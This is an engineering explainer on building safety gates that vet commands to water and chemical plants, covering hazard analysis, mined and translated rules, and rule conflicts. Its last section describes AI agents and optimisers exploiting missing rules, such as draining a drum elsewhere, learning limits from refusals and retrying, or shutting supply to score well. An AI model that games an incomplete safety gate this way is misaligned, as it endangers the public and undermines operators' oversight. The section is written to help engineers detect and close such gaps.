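System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, suits a gate particularly well because it examines commands. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. For each command in the diagram, it considers four ways the command could be unsafe. For "stop the pump", these are:

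| How it could be unsafe | What happens at the tank | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The pump overfills the tank | Stop the pump before the level reaches 4.5 m |
| The plant is in the wrong state | The other pump is broken, so no water comes in | Keep the last working pump on unless the tank can wait for its restart |
| The timing or order is wrong | The pump stops before its outlet valve shuts, and water runs backwards | Shut the valve first |
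| The stop is too long or too short | The tank drains, or the pump wears out | Stay off for at least five minutes, and restart before the point of no return |

A gate can enforce the last three constraints but not the first, because there is no command for it to check. An alarm or a local controller has to enforce the first one.

With a simulator, engineers can often write one rule about the outcome instead of many rules about commands. For example, the rule p ≥ 1.4 covers low pressure caused by a closed valve, a stopped pump or a transfer to the neighbouring reservoir, if the simulator models all three.

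Both methods depend on what the team knows. A HAZOP usually considers one deviation at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two deviations combine. If an STPA diagram omits a technician with a local control panel, the analysis also omits that technician's commands. Either analysis becomes outdated when the plant changes.

Rules based on a plant's existing protection can also have the same gaps. In OperAItor, the hazards covered by the admissibility rules come from the plant's eleven interlocks, and Vyas and Mercangöz chose the interlocks' responses for the benchmark without a formal HAZOP. Any hazard missing from the interlocks is therefore likely to be missing from the rules too.

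### Rules from operating data

Software can also search a plant's records for conditions that always held. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, did this for SWaT, the small water-treatment plant mentioned earlier. Their program turns the records into simple statements, such as "this pump is on" or "this level is rising at about its usual filling rate". It then looks for pairs in which the second statement was true whenever the first was, and discards pairs that occurred too rarely.

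The program learned from five days of normal operation and used two more days to limit false alarms. The researchers then tested the rules on four days that included 36 types of attack. For comparison, they used 38 rules that the plant's designers had written. SWaT records one reading per second, so the false-positive rates can be converted to seconds of false alarm per day of normal operation.

| Rules | Number | Attack types detected | False-positive rate | False alarm per day |
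|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the design | 38 | 18 of 36 | 0.51% | 441 seconds |
| Mined, strict setting | 5,805 | 19 of 36 | 0.03% | 26 seconds |
| Mined, looser setting | 17,737 | 33 of 36 | 0.12% | 104 seconds |

The looser set found far more attacks than the designers' rules and raised about a quarter as many false alarms. But an attack counted as detected if the rules flagged a larger share of readings during it than during normal operation, which is a lenient standard. If the share has to be more than five times as large, the three counts fall to 15, 15 and 31.

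Some of the gain came from more accurate thresholds. In a related test plant for water distribution, a designer's rule that a certain valve is off whenever a tank's level is below 60 caused 55 false positives, while a mined version with a threshold of 59.04 caused none. Mining also found rules linking stages that were not next to each other. These made up about 65% of the mined SWaT rules, while the designers' rules covered only single or neighbouring stages.

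Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *INVARLLM*, gave the SWaT plant's manuals to five language models, which proposed 80 different relationships, such as a tank's level changing with its inflow and outflow. Of these, 38 passed a statistical check against the plant's records. Using those 38, the system detected 29 of the 36 attacks and raised no false alarms.

The claim of no false alarms depends on counting an alarm as correct if any part of it overlapped an attack. The system raised 22 alarms lasting 21 minutes on average, and 57% of the total alarm time fell outside the attacks. The alarms covered only 22% of the attack time. At most about a fifth of randomly placed alarms would have overlapped an attack, so the system did respond to attacks. But the method compares readings over windows of 10 minutes or more, which is far too slow for a breaker.

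Both studies looked for attacks in sensor readings, and a rule that detects them well may be useless in a gate. For example, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that fits an equation relating each tank's level to its measured flows. The method keeps the equation if it explains at least 60% of the variation, and sets a tolerance of 1.5 times the error that only one normal reading in a thousand exceeds. Such an equation can expose a false sensor reading, but a simulator that conserves water obeys it in every rollout, whatever the command, so the gate would never refuse a command because of it. The equation is more useful for checking the snapshot before the rollout starts.

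Mined rules also describe what is usual, which may not be what is safe. One of Feng and colleagues' rules for the distribution plant said that when one pump is off, two others are off too. It flagged 95% of the readings in an attack meant to burst pipes, and no designer's rule could detect that attack. But if the operators had never needed the other two pumps without the first, a gate with this rule would block them from starting alone in an emergency. For the tank, records from a mild autumn might give a minimum level of 2.6 metres, and the gate would then block a safe 22-minute pump stop. Feng and colleagues warn that records covering only part of normal operation can cause many false alarms. The opposite mistake, allowing a harmful command, is harder to notice. If operators have been wearing out the pump for years, the program will learn that as normal.

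### Rules from written documents

Regulations and operating manuals already contain many rules, which the translation tools mentioned earlier can turn into temporal logic. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), language models are now the most common approach to this translation and outperform earlier neural translators on shared tests.

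But *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) still describes the task as an open problem. One difficulty is that a sentence may refer to the same thing more than once. In "if the level drops below the minimum, it must return there within three minutes", the software has to work out what "it" and "there" refer to.

An accuracy figure can refer to whether formulas are valid or whether they have the expected meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) tests the two separately. Small language models improved most in meaning when they received relevant examples and could produce only valid formulas. A valid formula can still be useless, like the deadline rule F[0,35] (h ≥ 2) in the earlier example.

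A formula's meaning is harder to score. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) counts exact matches with a reference formula, then adds the other answers that a second language model judges equivalent. That model could misread a sentence in the same way as the translator. The paper uses a judge partly because a correct translation may use different names from the reference. A plant has fixed names for its quantities, so its engineers can instead evaluate the translated and reference formulas on thousands of simulated runs and examine every run where they disagree.

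A gate needs all of its rules to be right, so the translator's accuracy on each rule must be very high. If a translator gets each rule right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all of a plant's 40 rules are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. For a 95% chance that all 40 are right, the translator would have to get each rule right 99.87% of the time.

Even a perfect translator can't supply numbers that the text does not contain. German traffic law requires drivers to keep a distance "large enough" to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a safety check for language models that choose driving manoeuvres, uses this formula:

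```
distance = v² / (2a) − v_ahead² / (2a_ahead) + v × t
```

Here v and v_ahead are the speeds of the two vehicles, a and a_ahead are how hard each can brake, and t is the reaction time. At 30 metres per second, with both vehicles braking at 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of one second, the safe distance is 30 metres. It rises to 41 metres if the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared, and to 71 metres if the reaction time is also two seconds. The law does not specify which of these distances is right. Similarly, if a water regulation requires "adequate pressure", an engineer has to choose the minimum pressure, where to measure it and how short a dip to ignore.

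People are not reliable at checking sets of formal rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether sets of STL rules would keep a simulated player safe and still let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45%. They also tended to approve the rules, so they were less accurate on invalid sets than on valid ones. In a safety review, this bias could lead reviewers to accept flawed rules.

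*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests making formulas easier to check by adding timeline drawings and short explanations that match each part of the formula to the original sentence. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that produces example runs for a formula, and reports that it helped even researchers with a background in logic find differences between what they had written and what they meant.

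Documents also leave out local hazards. A national standard may set a minimum tap pressure, but it won't cover a particular tank whose overflow pipe empties beside the pump house.

### Looking for missing rules

Engineers can write a set of commands known to be harmful, hide it from the people who write the rules, and count how many the gate refuses. Vyas and Mercangöz did something similar in the offline test described earlier, in which the admissibility rules blocked 12 of 20 bad proposals. Of those 12, four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six were requests for a blowdown or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. The eight that passed are more useful for improving the rules, because each one points to a possible gap.

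Engineers can also get a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 16, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 16 / 0.6, or about 27. Together the teams have found 24, so about three are missing. But engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards, which can make the estimate too low. If the lists shared 15 hazards instead of 12, the estimated total would be about 21. The teams would have found 21 between them, so they might wrongly conclude that none were missing.

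Engineers should also check that each rule can fail. They can search for a run that breaks it, using the falsification methods described earlier. If the search finds none, the plant may be unable to break the rule, the formula may be trivially true, or the simulator may leave out the relevant physics. A rule against pressure surges, for example, can never fail in a steady-state simulator. A rule that begins with "if" needs a test run in which the condition occurs, since otherwise the rule passes without being tested.

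Engineers can test the list against past accidents. For Taum Sauk, they could replay the final hours of pumping once with the sensor readings and once with the true water level. A maximum-level rule would block further pumping only in the second replay, so the fault lay in the readings. In the Venera 16 case, the command would pass a simulation of Vega 1 even with perfect data, because no rule mentioned the other spacecraft.

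When a released command ends badly, engineers can check whether the plant broke any of the rules. If it broke a rule that the simulation satisfied, the prediction was wrong. If it followed every rule, a rule is missing. This check works well for an overflow, which happens within the hour. A worn pump may fail months later, so someone has to compare maintenance records and customer complaints with the gate's log.

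None of these tests can prove that the list is complete, because they all use hazards that somebody has imagined or that have already happened. A long record without harm provides some evidence. If a gate releases 20 commands a day for a year and none causes harm, the rate of harmful releases is probably below about 0.04%, by the same calculation as for random sampling. This estimate applies only to similar commands under similar conditions, so it is of little use for predicting the rate during a drought or with a new AI agent that operates the pumps differently.

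### Allowing only familiar conditions

One alternative to listing every hazard is to keep the plant within a small range where it has run safely for years. For the tank, this operating envelope could be a level between 2.6 and 3.8 metres, a pressure between 2 and 5 bar, and at most one pump change every 15 minutes. The gate blocks any command that would break these limits, even if nobody can say what would go wrong.

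Fixed limits protect against some hazards that nobody listed. Dirty water can flow back into a water main only if the pressure there is unusually low, so a minimum pressure limit helps even if the team never thought of reverse flow. Fixed limits worked similarly in Joo and Kim's trial on a real air-handling plant, where agents could make only small changes to one setpoint.

But an envelope covers only the quantities it includes. If someone shuts off the tank, the level stays at 3.0 metres and the pressure stays normal while the water slowly becomes stagnant. To detect this, the engineers would have to include the flow through the tank, and they might not think of that unless they already knew about stagnation.

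An envelope is still a good default for routine operation, because refusing a command usually does little harm when the plant is steady. During a large fire, however, operators may have to let the level fall below 2.6 metres or raise the pressure above 5 bar. They need a wider set of limits for emergencies, with a person deciding when to use it.

### Rules that block the right command

A rule can also cause harm by blocking a command the plant needs. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in Warsaw on a wet runway. After touchdown, an A320 slows with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. The spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's software allowed them only when sensors indicated that it was on the ground.

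The software allowed reverse thrust only when there was weight on both main landing gear legs. It allowed the spoilers only when there was weight on both legs or the wheels were spinning fast. The pilots had tilted the aircraft to compensate for an expected crosswind, so the right wheels touched down about nine seconds before the left ones, and the right wheels did not spin fast enough on the wet surface. By the time the spoilers and reverse thrust started, the aircraft had passed the middle of the runway. It ran off the end, and two of the 70 people on board died. The accident also had other causes, including the pilots' high speed and late touchdown.

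The A320's rule was meant to prevent accidents like that of Lauda Air Flight 004 in 1991, when a thrust reverser opened while the Boeing 767 was climbing and all 223 people on board died. But the rule equated "weight on both legs" with "on the ground", and in a tilted landing the aircraft can be on the ground for a few seconds before both legs bear weight. Testing the rule only with an aircraft in flight would never have revealed this mistake. Engineers therefore also need a list of commands that the gate must release, including urgent ones in unusual conditions.

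Two sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose the tank is at 4.0 metres and the pumps start supplying 0.08 cubic metres per second. Consumption then drops unexpectedly to 0.03, so the level rises by 0.06 metres per minute and reaches the 4.5-metre limit after 8.3 minutes. But the rule against pump wear requires the pumps to run for ten minutes, so the gate blocks the stop command and the level reaches 4.6 metres.

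Engineers can search for such conflicts in advance by looking for states from which no sequence of commands satisfies every rule. They can then rank the rules, so that preventing an overflow takes priority over protecting the pump. The right order is not always obvious. When the reactor pressure in OperAItor reaches its first limit, the interlock stops the heating and opens the vent. It leaves the feed on, although stopping it may seem safest, because the incoming liquid and its reaction absorb heat.

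### Optimisers and AI agents

An incomplete list is more dangerous when the proposer searches hard for the best permitted command. Human operators often keep margins that no rule requires, such as holding the tank near 3.0 metres out of habit when the rule allows 2.0. If no rule reserves water for firefighting, an optimiser that minimises the electricity bill will let the level fall to 2.0 metres by the end of the expensive hours whenever that saves money. The town then loses 50 cubic metres of reserve, enough to supply a fire hydrant at 20 litres per second for about 42 minutes.

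Maximising robustness instead can be worse. If the only rule is the minimum tank level, shutting the valve to the town gives an excellent score because the tank never drains, even though nobody gets water.

A larger search also finds more gaps. Suppose one in 10,000 permitted plans causes a harm that no rule covers. A person who considers three plans will almost never find one, but an optimiser that compares 50,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If one of these harmful plans is the cheapest, the optimiser will choose it.

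AI agents can do the same without intending to exploit the rules. In OperAItor's scenario S06, agents trying to fix a pressure problem drained a drum elsewhere in the plant. Agents can also learn the limits from refusals, as Joo and Kim's agents did, and each retry gives them another chance to find a gap.

Engineers can find some signs of missing rules in the gate's log. If operators usually left a margin of 60 centimetres from a limit and the agent usually leaves five, the agent is running the plant in conditions nobody has much experience with, even if it has never broken a rule. Engineers could then require a larger margin until they have reviewed the hazards near the limit. They can also monitor a few measures that the agent neither sees nor optimises, such as chlorine at distant taps, pump vibration and customer complaints. If these get worse while every command passes, they should look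 for a missing rule before giving the agent more authority.
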